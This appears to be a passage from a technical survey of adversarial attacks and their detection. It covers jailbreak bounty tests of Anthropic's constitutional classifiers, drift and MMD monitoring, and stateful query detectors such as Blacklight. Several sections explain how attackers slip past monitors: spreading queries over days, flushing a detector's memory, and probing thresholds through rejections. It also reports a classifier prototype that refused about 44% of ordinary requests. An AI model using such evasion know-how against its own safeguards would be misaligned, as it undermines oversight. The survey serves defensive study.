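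The case also shows that using a reusable change can take less skill than discovering it. Skylight had to reverse-engineer a commercial product to find the attack, but the CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could then apply the method to any program they had, without rewriting the program. Skylight published its findings before the company had a chance to fix the flaw, but withheld the details needed to copy the attack.

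A shared weakness also gives the defender one thing to repair. Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said the flaw was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular material and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. The center based this judgment on attacks against similar neural networks in other fields, not on a test of the patched product.

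### Universal jailbreaks

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to answer them anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a jailbreak universal if it reliably works on the vast majority of questions in some field and produces detailed, specific answers. The attacker uses the same method for different questions, much as the same universal perturbation can be added to different images.

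Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defend a language model with two classifiers. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the reply as it appears and can stop it partway through. The classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes according to a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A jailbreak against this system has to evade the classifiers as well as get the model to answer.

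To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' reports that these people spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it earned at least half the marks of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

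None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. They believe many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their marks suggest, because the participants had mostly exploited the marking system.

The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too much, blocking about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. An improved system raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. However, the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype. The improved system faced only automated attacks, of which it blocked over 95%, and it covered only chemical weapons.

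### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first retested the earlier design, and this time participants found universal jailbreaks. Four attacks got answers to all eight new test questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' estimates. The researchers then tried three new designs. The first evaluates each reply together with the user's message, the second uses a classifier that needs little compute to select conversations for closer checking, and the third replaces that classifier with a simple calculation on the language model's internal activity.

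A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight. Computation figures are relative to the earlier design.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computation |
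|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Reply judged with the message | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the first new design, because only about 5.5% of conversations go on to the more computationally demanding classifier. The final system refuses one ordinary request in 2,000.

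The evidence for greater security is weaker. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the earlier design, we would expect 3.7, but we would still see one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the design in the third row, we would expect 1.7, so finding only one is almost no evidence of greater security. These estimates treat the attempts as independent, which is a simplification because testers learn from their failures.

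The finding of no universal jailbreaks also depends on how Cunningham and colleagues define the term. The one serious attack on the final system got answers to six or seven of the eight questions. That is arguably "the vast majority" that the 2025 definition requires, but answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's may not meet the rest of the definition. The table also shows zero for the system in the third row, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

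A jailbreak can also make the answers it obtains less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had worked on the earlier design. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Spammers face the same trade-off when disguising an advertisement makes it sell less. The gap between the two attacks suggests that there may be others that reduce accuracy less.

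### When one answer is enough

Sharma and colleagues rank universal jailbreaks above single failures because they worry most about a novice trying to carry out a long technical process. A novice needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The attacker's goal is therefore stricter than the many-inputs goal, since one missing answer can stop the whole process.

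They illustrate this with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If ten steps all require detailed answers, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time at each step, that chance rises to about 60%. The model assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult, and the calculation allows no second attempts, so the real gap could be much smaller.

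One harmful answer can be enough. A trained chemist may be missing only one of ten steps, and a novice may be able to find the other nine elsewhere. Both have a chosen-input goal, and their chance of success depends on how well the system protects that particular answer. In the 2025 test, no one had a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Under the generous half-detail standard, the most resistant question was jailbroken in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so someone who needed only the easiest answer had many jailbreaks to choose from.

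The measures in the 2026 study miss this kind of failure. An attack that reliably extracted one dangerous answer but failed on the other seven questions would count as neither a universal jailbreak nor a high-risk vulnerability. This may be a reasonable way to set priorities for a long process with many difficult steps. Where a single answer could do most of the harm, the developer would need to report results for each question separately and to choose questions that a real attacker would need answered, as Sharma and colleagues recommend.

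## Detecting attacks from changes in the stream of inputs

A spammer who sends 200 disguised messages leaves more evidence than one who sends a single message. Stream monitoring relies on this difference. The defender tracks statistics of all incoming inputs, such as how many look suspicious, and investigates when they shift. Indiscriminate attacks are easier to notice than targeted ones only if four conditions hold, and any of them can fail.

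| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The attacker sends many inputs | An any-input attacker may end up using only one |
| The attack inputs differ measurably from normal ones | The attacker can imitate normal inputs |
| Enough of them arrive within one monitoring period | The attacker can spread them over weeks or months |
| Normal traffic is stable | Harmless inputs change too, which causes false alarms or hides an attack |

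Only an attacker who wants to succeed on many inputs has to send many. An attacker targeting one chosen input may still send more than an attacker who can use any input, if the chosen input takes thousands of probes to corrupt. A defender can look for these probes by comparing queries with one another.

### Counting suspicious inputs

Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless inputs and 30% of attack inputs. In a period with 10,000 harmless inputs, it flags 100 on average. If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so 110 flags would not be unusual, but 130 would be rare. The table shows what happens when some of the 10,000 inputs are attacks.

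| Attacks among 10,000 inputs | Expected flags | Standard deviations above normal | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 100.3 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 106 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 200 | 158 | 5.8 | 38% |

The defender would almost certainly notice 200 attacks, even though the detector misses 70% of them and most flags are false alarms. A single attack adds about 0.3 flags on average, too few to notice in the total. Checking each flag by hand wouldn't help much, because more than 99% would be false and the detector would probably have missed the attack.

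A wide choice of inputs can therefore make an attacker harder to detect. With good local models, Suya and colleagues needed only 20 queries for ten successes on CIFAR-10. Twenty attacks would add about six flags in this example, well within the normal variation.

If the defender raises the alarm at three standard deviations above normal, an alarm becomes more likely than not once an attacker sends about 100 inputs in the period. Over a longer period, the defender can detect attacks that make up a smaller share of the traffic, but more attacks are needed to trigger the alarm. With a million inputs, the threshold is about 1,000 attacks. If attacks make up half as large a share of the traffic, the defender needs four times as many inputs to detect them equally clearly.

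An attacker can exploit this by spreading the attacks out. If the 200 attacks arrive over 20 periods, each period has ten of them and about three extra flags. Even a defender who adds up all 20 periods would see only 58 extra flags against a standard deviation of 44. Waiting has drawbacks for the attacker, especially if the trick might stop working before the campaign is over.

The standard deviation of 10 is also correct only if harmless inputs are independent, and they often aren't. If the detector wrongly flags a company newsletter that goes to 300 employees, the count jumps by 300 without an attack.

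### When normal traffic changes

The false alarm rate does not stay at 1% either. If it rises to 1.6% because customers have started writing about a new product, the defender sees 160 flags, about as many as when the inputs include 200 attacks.

Gradual changes in legitimate data can raise a detector's false-positive rate if its threshold stays fixed. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) simulates such changes to test a detector for attacks on graph data, which describe linked items such as the accounts in a network. The false-positive rate starts at 5%. After 20 simulated steps, it is 6.1% on one dataset and 7.1% on the other. In a harsher simulation, where each item also changes in ways that its neighbours don't share, it reaches 13.2% on the second dataset.

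Even these small increases would make a count of flags an unreliable sign of attack. With 10,000 harmless inputs and a 5% rate, the defender expects 500 flags and a standard deviation of about 22. A rate of 6.1% adds 110 flags, or five standard deviations. If the detector caught 30% of attacks, about 440 of them would have the same effect.

The defender can recalibrate the monitor on recent traffic, but unless someone labels the recent inputs, a slow attack campaign then becomes part of the monitor's baseline. For malware, labelling requires experts to take programs apart, or long runs in an isolated environment, and *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that neither method scales.

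### The maximum mean discrepancy test

A flag count requires a detector that already recognises some attacks. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test needs only a reference set of harmless inputs, and estimates whether a new batch could have come from the same distribution. It works as follows:

1. Choose a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a speed set by its "bandwidth".
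2. Compute the average similarity within the reference set, within the batch, and between the two.
3. Combine them: MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)], where *x* and *x*′ come from the reference set and *y* and *y*′ from the batch.
4. Shuffle the two sets together, split them at random and compute MMD² again. Repeat this many times.
5. Raise an alarm if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

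For example, if the average similarity is 0.40 within the reference set, 0.46 within the batch and 0.40 between them, MMD² is 0.40 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.06. If only 5% of the random splits give more than 0.02, the batch is suspicious.

The 5% false-alarm rate is per batch, so a system that receives 10,000 harmless inputs a day and tests them in batches of 50 would run 200 tests and get about ten false alarms a day. An alarm also doesn't identify which inputs in the batch are attacks.

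Attacks are harder to detect in mixed batches. If a share *p* of the batch consists of attacks, MMD² is only *p*² times what it would be for a batch of nothing but attacks. At 20% attacks it falls to 4% of its full value, and at 2%, as in the flag-count example, it falls to 0.04%. The random variation in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so the defender needs about 1/*p*² times as many inputs. If 50 inputs are enough when all of them are attacks, it would take about 1,250 at 20% attacks and 125,000 at 2%. These figures are rough, but they show why results for purely adversarial batches are a poor guide to detection in ordinary traffic.

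### The dispute over whether the test works

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied the test to handwritten digits, Android apps and medical samples. Every suspicious batch consisted entirely of attack inputs. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test flagged the batch in all 200 repetitions. The table shows the smallest batch size that met this standard.

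| Attack | Digits | Android apps | Medical samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step along the gradient | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Changes to a few influential features | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 10 | 10 | not tested |
| Attack on a decision tree | over 500 | 50 | 50 |

The test missed only the decision-tree attack, which changed about one pixel per digit and so left the images statistically almost the same as the originals. The test responds to how much the inputs have changed, whether or not the change causes an error. For example, mirroring the digits moved them further from the originals (MMD 0.306) than the few-features attack did (0.14).

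The result didn't hold against stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran the same test and found that it usually couldn't distinguish adversarial images from natural ones, according to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Their attack used optimisation to find smaller changes. The test failed to detect it in batches of 100 digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with a batch of all 10,000 test images.

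Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10, but argued that the fault was in how earlier researchers had used the test. They identified three problems:

- A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar two pictures are. They instead compared the features in the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier, where natural and adversarial images look very different.
- Nobody had tuned the kernel to detect attacks. They used part of each incoming batch to choose the kernel settings that best separated it from the reference set, and tested the rest.
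- Attack inputs may depend on one another, for example if the attacker makes four versions of each picture. Shuffling assumes independence, and without it the test raises too many false alarms. They replaced the shuffling with a method that allows for dependence.

The repaired test detected each of the six kinds of attack tried more often than any alternative did, mostly in batches of 500. It also did better than the alternatives on mixtures of natural and adversarial images.

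They then assumed that the attacker knew about the test. When the attacker tried to fool both the classifier and the test, the test still detected the attack, and the share of altered images that fooled the classifier fell from 100% to 61%. This is encouraging for the defender, since trying to hide from the test made the attack less harmful. But the attacker could only prepare for a fixed version of the kernel, because the defender retunes it on each new batch.

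### Results from 2025 and 2026

Why should hiding reduce the harm? Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, give a partial answer for classifiers with two labels. They prove that

error rate on attack inputs ≤ error rate on clean inputs + distance between the two distributions.

If the classifier is accurate on clean inputs, an attacker can't make it fail often without changing the distribution of inputs. This constrains an attacker who wants many errors, but it hardly restricts one who needs a single error, because one input has almost no effect on the distribution of the whole stream.

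The proof also assumes that the same rule determines the correct label for clean and attack inputs. That is reasonable for a photograph with slightly altered pixels, but not for fraud. A forged invoice can have exactly the same words and layout as a genuine one, so the same features can have two different correct labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who deliberately preserve the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, and concludes that monitors without labels cannot detect this fraud. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the general limit that, without labels, one can detect a change in the inputs but not a change only in which labels are correct.

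For altered images, the newest tests need far fewer inputs than earlier ones. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) first found that the MMD test on classifier features detected 91% of attack batches with 100 inputs, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. They argue that MMD mostly captures a shift in the average and misses other signs of an attack.

Their own test adds a measure of how widely a batch's features are spread, because attacks push images away from where natural ones lie. It also measures how the features respond when the defender adds random noise, because attack images tend to be close to a decision boundary and are therefore less stable. With these additions, the test detected nearly every attack in batches of ten images when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

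The studies make different assumptions about how much of each batch is hostile.

| Study | Inputs per batch | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 10 to 500 | all |
| Gao and colleagues | mostly 500 | all, and mixtures in varying proportions |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 to 80 | from all down to 20% |

Even the lowest share that Zhou and colleagues tested is ten times the share in the flag-count example. A share that high might be realistic for a service under heavy attack, or for a defender who can group traffic by account so that one attacker's inputs are in the same batch. It is much less realistic for a large mail provider that tests everyone's messages together. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless changes can set off the alarm, and suggest using the alarm to trigger further defences or a human check.

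The method has spread beyond images. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses MMD to compare batches of queries to a language model with batches of harmless queries. It is meant to catch people copying the model rather than evasion, but its way of setting the alarm threshold would carry over easily. The threshold comes from comparing harmless batches with one another, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

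### Repetitive and diverse campaigns

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, studied how well varying the inputs protects a campaign from a defender who blocks copies of known attacks. Their indiscriminate attacker knows which features the classifier uses, can send 1,000 probes and learns only whether the classifier accepts each one. The campaign has 2,000 inputs.

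They measured success by the effective attack rate, the share of the campaign that the classifier accepts. For diversity they used three measures, computed only on the accepted inputs:

- the standard deviation, which shows how far the inputs spread around their average;
- the average distance from each input to its five nearest neighbours, which is small if the inputs form tight clusters;
- the average link in the shortest network that connects all the inputs, which also reflects how far apart the clusters are.

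They compared two strategies. In the more repetitive one, the attacker starts from one accepted input, looks for others nearby, and fills the campaign with variations and blends of these. In the more diverse one, the attacker uses the probes to train a simple copy of the classifier, then uses the copy to search a much wider area for acceptable inputs.

Against a linear classifier, the repetitive campaigns had an average effective attack rate of 98% across ten datasets, and the diverse campaigns had 91%. The diverse campaigns did better when the defender used a blacklist, storing the first 2,000 attack inputs and blocking any of the next 2,000 that were sufficiently similar. Blacklisting stopped 45% of the repetitive attacks on average, but none of the diverse ones on eight of the ten datasets.

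The distances between inputs explain why. On the spam dataset, which has 57 features, the blacklist blocked anything within about 0.75 of a stored attack. The average link between inputs was 0.79 in the repetitive campaign and 1.39 in the diverse one, so many new attacks in the repetitive campaign fell within the blocking distance of an old one. Increasing that distance would catch more attacks but would also start to block legitimate mail.

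These success rates probably exaggerate the danger. Sethi and Kantardzic counted any accepted combination of features as a successful attack, without checking that it would work as spam or as a network intrusion. On several datasets, the classifiers accepted at least nine in ten of the attacker's exploratory probes, which suggests that they treated large regions with little real data as legitimate. An attacker who has to keep a sales pitch intact has fewer combinations of features to choose from.

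A test like MMD should also detect a campaign in such empty regions, even if the campaign defeats a blacklist, because varying the inputs avoids repeats but doesn't by itself make them look normal.

### Adversarial drift

Machine-learning engineers call a change in the data over time "concept drift", and many systems already monitor for it. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) argue that drift caused by an attacker, or adversarial drift, is a special case because it affects only the malicious inputs, depends on the classifier the attacker is trying to evade, and is always intended to make that classifier perform worse.

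A general-purpose drift monitor can miss an evasion attack. One such monitor trains many classifiers on different subsets of the features and counts the inputs on which they disagree. In simulations, the attacker probed the system, trained a similar group of classifiers on its answers, and discarded any input on which the group disagreed. The remaining inputs had misleading values for most of the features at once, so the monitor detected no increase in disagreement.

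One defense is to hide some information from the attacker. The defender splits the features between two classifiers, each accurate by itself. One makes the decisions that users see, while the other stays hidden and is used only to check whether the two disagree. Suppose legitimate inputs have *X*₁ = 1 and *X*₂ = 1, malicious ones have 0 for both, and the visible classifier uses only *X*₁. By probing, an attacker can learn to set *X*₁ to 1 but can't learn that *X*₂ matters. If the attacker leaves *X*₂ at 0, the hidden classifier disagrees with the visible one.

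The defender tracks a running average of disagreements over roughly the last 500 inputs. If this average moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, the defender labels the next 500 inputs, checks whether accuracy has dropped, and retrains both classifiers if it has. In the main simulations, the stream had 20,000 inputs and the attack began halfway through. The table gives the accuracy over the whole stream.

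| Dataset | No monitoring | Older drift monitor | Hidden classifier | All inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements (people or bots) | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

When the features were redistributed after each attack, the hidden classifier came within about three points of a system that had every label, while using labels for only 2.5% of the inputs. Keeping the same features hidden protects them from an attacker who returns, but it lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets and caused a few more false alarms.

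However, half of the inputs in these streams were malicious, and once the attack began, every malicious input was an attack. A single attack input can move the running average by at most 0.2 percentage points. The method suits large campaigns, and Sethi and Kantardzic present it as a way to recover from attacks rather than to prevent the first one.

They also tested less hostile streams with synthetic data. When 10% of the inputs were malicious and the defender could label only a tenth of the inputs collected after an alarm, a random selection contained 10% malicious inputs, too few for good retraining. Choosing up to half of the selection from inputs on which the two classifiers disagreed raised the malicious share to 43%. The retrained system's F-measure, a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.72 to 0.86. This is useful for mail filters, where a person may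 have time to look at only a few hundred messages.

An attacker may also try to evade the drift detector itself. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examined malware classifiers together with the drift detectors that monitor them. They found that attacks on classifiers work differently against drift detectors, which have a different purpose and use different techniques. A defender therefore can't use a classifier's resistance to an attack to predict the drift detector's resistance.

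### When a stricter classifier hides its failures

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) shows that making a classifier stricter in response to evasion can make the remaining attacks harder to detect. A strict classifier might accept only inputs that resemble known legitimate ones in every feature.

Their simplest illustration has *N* features that are each 0 or 1, and the known legitimate input has 1 everywhere. A lenient classifier that checks only one feature accepts half of all random inputs, but an accepted input matches the legitimate one with probability only 1/2^(*N*−1), which is 1 in 512 for ten features. A strict classifier that checks all the features accepts only the legitimate input, so a random input is accepted with probability 1/2^*N*, or 1 in 1,024 for ten features.

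They then attacked real classifiers. In the table, "lenient" means an ordinary classifier trained on both legitimate and malicious examples, and "strict" means one trained only on legitimate examples. The last column gives the share of successful attacks on which a group of 50 classifiers substantially disagreed. A drift monitor could use this kind of disagreement as a signal.

| Dataset | Classifier | Attacks accepted | Attacks resembling legitimate data | Attacks causing disagreement |
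|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | Strict | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| | Lenient | 89% | 0% | 85% |
| Synthetic, 10 features | Strict | 4% | 67% | 0% |
| | Lenient | 99% | 10% | 28% |
| Mouse movements | Strict | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| | Lenient | 99% | 1% | 14% |

The strict classifier always accepted fewer attacks, but none of those it accepted caused disagreement. The resemblance figures are weaker evidence, because Sethi and colleagues measured resemblance with the same type of model they used as the strict classifier, and an attack that fools one such model tends to fool another.

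Whether this justifies a more lenient classifier depends on the attacker's goal and the data. For mouse movements, the strict classifier still let through 88% of attacks, so the defender gained little resistance and lost the warning signal. With ten synthetic features, it reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 4%, which would ruin most bulk campaigns. An attacker who needs only one success, on any input, could still get it by trying often enough. Against a lenient classifier, though, that attacker's first attempt would almost certainly succeed, and the one extra disagreement it added to the stream would be too small a change to notice.

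## Detecting the search for an attack from past queries

One attack input barely changes the statistics of a large stream, but the attacker may have sent thousands of other inputs while preparing it. Lowd and Meek's spammer sent 3,083 test messages to find useful words, and most were copies of one message with a different word added. Thousands of near-copies sent to one mailbox stand out, even though the finished advertisement, padded with 59 ordinary words, might look unremarkable.

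In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested using a clustering algorithm to group all the inputs a classifier has judged by similarity. If a large cluster suddenly appears near the decision boundary, someone may be probing the system. They compared this to detecting port scans, in which an intruder tries one network port after another to find a way into a computer. Port scanning had already become an arms race between scanners and detectors. The researchers described their ideas about defences as speculative.

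### How stateful detection works

Later researchers turned the suggestion into working systems. Stateful detection keeps a record of past queries and compares each new one with it:

1. Encode the query as a short code, so that similar queries get similar codes.
2. Compare the code with stored codes, either from the same account or from all users.
3. Count the close matches, or measure how close the nearest ones are.
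4. If the query is too similar to earlier ones, reject it or act against the account.

Suppose the code for an email is the set of words it contains, and the similarity of two emails is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either. If an attacker makes two copies of a message with 200 different words and adds a different new word to each, the copies share 200 of 202 words, a similarity of 99%. Two unrelated emails might score 15%. A threshold of 90% would separate these cases, but it would also flag a company that sends every customer the same invoice with a different name on it.

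*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first account-based detector of this kind. It uses a neural network trained to turn each CIFAR-10 image into 256 numbers that change little if the image is slightly rotated, shifted or brightened. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar past queries from the same account and raises an alarm if their average distance from the new query is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived as queries in random order. After an alarm, the provider cancels the account.

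In tests, two attacks that start with one chosen image and need one particular wrong label always succeeded eventually. One took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms, while the other took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both caused about one alarm per 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison and clears its memory after each alarm. Attacks that disguised their queries to look less alike still caused at least 100 alarms on average.

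This protects a service better when accounts are harder to get. An attacker could probably get 288 free email addresses, but 288 valid credit cards would be much harder to get.

### Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared each query with those of all users, so that opening new accounts would no longer help. The difficulty is speed. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million earlier ones, pixel by pixel, took them 23 minutes. Blacklight instead gives each picture a compact fingerprint:

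1. Round the pixel values, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Take every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs.
3. Put each run through a one-way hash function, which turns it into a random-looking number. A secret value added by the defender stops attackers from predicting the result.
4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
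5. Flag the picture if it shares more than a set number of these, such as 25, with any earlier picture.

If two pictures have *N* runs each and differ in *D* of them, the probability of a match is at most

Σ C(*N* − *D*, *k*) × C(*D*, 50 − *k*) / C(*N*, 50), summed over *k* from 26 to 50,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This is the chance of getting more than 25 shared runs in a random draw of 50. If a tenth of the runs differ, about 45 of the 50 should match, so the limit is almost 100%. It falls to about 44% if half of them differ, and to practically zero if three quarters do.

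Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries and flagged more than 90% of the queries in every type of attack but one. The exception starts from a picture that already has the desired label, and Blacklight detected it after fewer than 40 queries on average. When the system rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded. Under the same policy, the earlier account-based detector flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries, and 78–100% of attacks succeeded. This comparison is a little unfair to the earlier detector, because Chen and colleagues designed it to close accounts rather than reject individual queries, and one alarm per 51 queries gives a flag rate of just under 2%.

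Li, Shan and colleagues also considered banning users or giving them misleading answers. A ban locks out an innocent user after a false alarm, while an attacker can continue from another account. Misleading answers take more computation, and the defender must avoid giving the attacker a correct one. The team chose to reject queries instead, because a harmless user then loses only the answer to one query.

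### The traces each goal leaves

Searching for a way to corrupt one chosen input also makes the attack visible, because the queries are unusually similar. Li, Shan and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet pictures. Attackers with other goals can leave very different traces. In the table, "measured" means that researchers ran the attack and examined its queries, and "inferred" means that the trace follows from how the attack works.

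| Attack | Trace | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen input, found by querying | Up to thousands of near-copies of one seed | Measured |
| Many inputs, with a separate search for each | A group of near-copies for each seed | Measured for four searches at once |
| Any input, giving up early on each seed | Small groups spread over many seeds | Inferred |
| Many inputs, with one universal perturbation | Different pictures with the same faint pattern, and few near-copies | Inferred |
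| Any goal, by transfer attack | As little as one query per altered input | True by definition if the attacker prepares offline |

Chen and colleagues say their approach can't detect transfer attacks prepared without queries, and recommend combining it with a model trained to resist them. The 20 queries in Suya and colleagues' best transfer attack each used a different picture, so a detector would have found no near-copies. Some attackers must query the real system to train their copy of it, but *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* points out that they can use ordinary inputs, which needn't resemble one another.

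An attacker who gives up early on each image can also stay below the minimum number of similar queries a detector needs. In the earlier estimate for CIFAR-10, an attacker looking for weak images made up to 29 queries on each before moving on. Chen and colleagues' detector averages over 50 neighbours, so it would probably miss groups of 29. Blacklight needs only one close match and would probably detect most of them.

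### How often the attacker finishes first

A detector has to catch the search before it succeeds, which is harder when the input is weak. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes a test of three simple detectors, each with a memory of only 50 queries. One looks for small pixel differences, another uses a hash that tends to give similar pictures the same value, and the third is Blacklight. The researchers attacked 100 random CIFAR-10 images, once with access to the model's gradient and once using only its answers. Without a detector, every attack succeeded. The table shows how many succeeded before the detector caught them.

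| Detector | Ordinary model, gradient | Robust model, gradient | Ordinary model, answers only | Robust model, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 35 | 6 | 34 | 24 |
| Similarity hash | 49 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| Blacklight | 41 | 7 | 24 | 13 |

Training the model to resist attacks helped every detector, because the attacks then took longer and gave the detector more queries to compare. The successful attacks usually needed only a few rounds of queries.

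In these results, an attacker who can use any input has the advantage. Against Blacklight and the robust model, 13% of the attacks that used only the model's answers succeeded undetected. An attacker who abandoned each image after an alarm would need about eight images on average to succeed once, setting off about seven alarms along the way. An attacker who needed one particular image would have only a 13% chance of succeeding before the first alarm, assuming that image was typical.

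An attacker can also fill such a short memory with harmless queries to push out the earlier attack queries. This takes extra time and may cost money. A longer memory forces the attacker to send more harmless queries, but requires the defender to store more data.

### Looking at the whole sequence

An attacker can also use rejections to gradually learn the threshold of a similarity detector that compares queries in pairs, and then keep successive queries just far enough apart to avoid being flagged. But the queries still form a recognisable sequence, because the attacker tries many variations around one point, moves a short distance and tries many more.

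In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) look for this structure. Their system links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are only as similar as harmless pairs often are. Linked queries form groups, and each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Many moderately similar queries can therefore produce a high score even if no two are similar enough to cause an alarm by themselves. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network checks whether their shape resembles that of an attack.

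They tested six types of attack on four image collections, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. The system flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of harmless ones. The table compares the system with Blacklight. The third row covers attacks that learn from rejections, and the last row comes from a separate test on frames from face videos.

| | Blacklight | Query provenance analysis |
|---|---|---|
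| Attack queries flagged | 71% | 96% |
| Average queries before detection | 5 | 20 |
| Success rate of attacks that learn from rejections | 78% | 4% |
| Harmless video frames flagged | 31.7% | 0.23% |

The new system reacts more slowly because it waits for a group of at least 15 queries, so an attack on a weak input can succeed before the system detects it. Two of the attacks that learn from rejections still succeeded on 18% and 20% of CIFAR-10 images. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks can corrupt some images within ten queries.

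The best available evidence on how the choice of inputs affects detection comes from another test, which ran four searches at once. The system caught 97% of the attack queries when all four searches worked on the same image and 94% when they worked on different images, so spreading the searches over several images made little difference. But each search contributed 200 queries, far more than an attacker would use if they were looking for any weak input and gave up early on the others.

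The low false-positive rate is also less impressive when attacks are rarer. When attack queries made up 1% of traffic, about 98% of flagged queries belonged to attacks. If they made up 0.01% and the detection rates stayed the same, only about 20% of flagged queries would.

The system clears its memory every 24 hours, so an attacker could try to avoid detection by spreading queries over several days. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an average attack of 6,721 queries would then take 333 days, if the attacker stopped each day at the average number of queries before detection. But one of their attacks needed an average of only 167 queries per CIFAR-10 image, and the system took 45 queries to detect it. At 45 queries a day, that attack would take about four days.

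### Harmless queries that look alike

False alarms depend heavily on what ordinary users send. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Blacklight produced no false matches among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. Even different people's photographs of the same landmark did not match. But it flagged nearly a third of the video frames in the 2024 test, because consecutive frames can be almost identical. A security camera or a burst of holiday photographs could have the same effect.

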